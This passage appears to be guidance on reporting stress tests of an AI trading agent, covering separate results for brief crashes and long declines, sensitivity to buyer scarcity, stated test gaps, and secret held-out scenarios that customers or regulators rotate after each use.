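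The test report should give the trading agent's results for brief crashes and long declines separately, because stopping after a 3% loss suits a brief crash better and a single average can hide the most important result. It should also show how the results change when the simulated market has half or twice as many buyers. Buyers are likely to be scarce in a crisis, so the owner should know beforehand if the agent is safe only with twice as many.

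The developer should list what the tests left out and what would make the report out of date, such as a new model version or a new type of product. A developer who chooses all the scenarios can choose easy ones, even unintentionally. A customer or regulator can guard against this by keeping some scenarios secret, running them once the agent is finished, and replacing them after each use.
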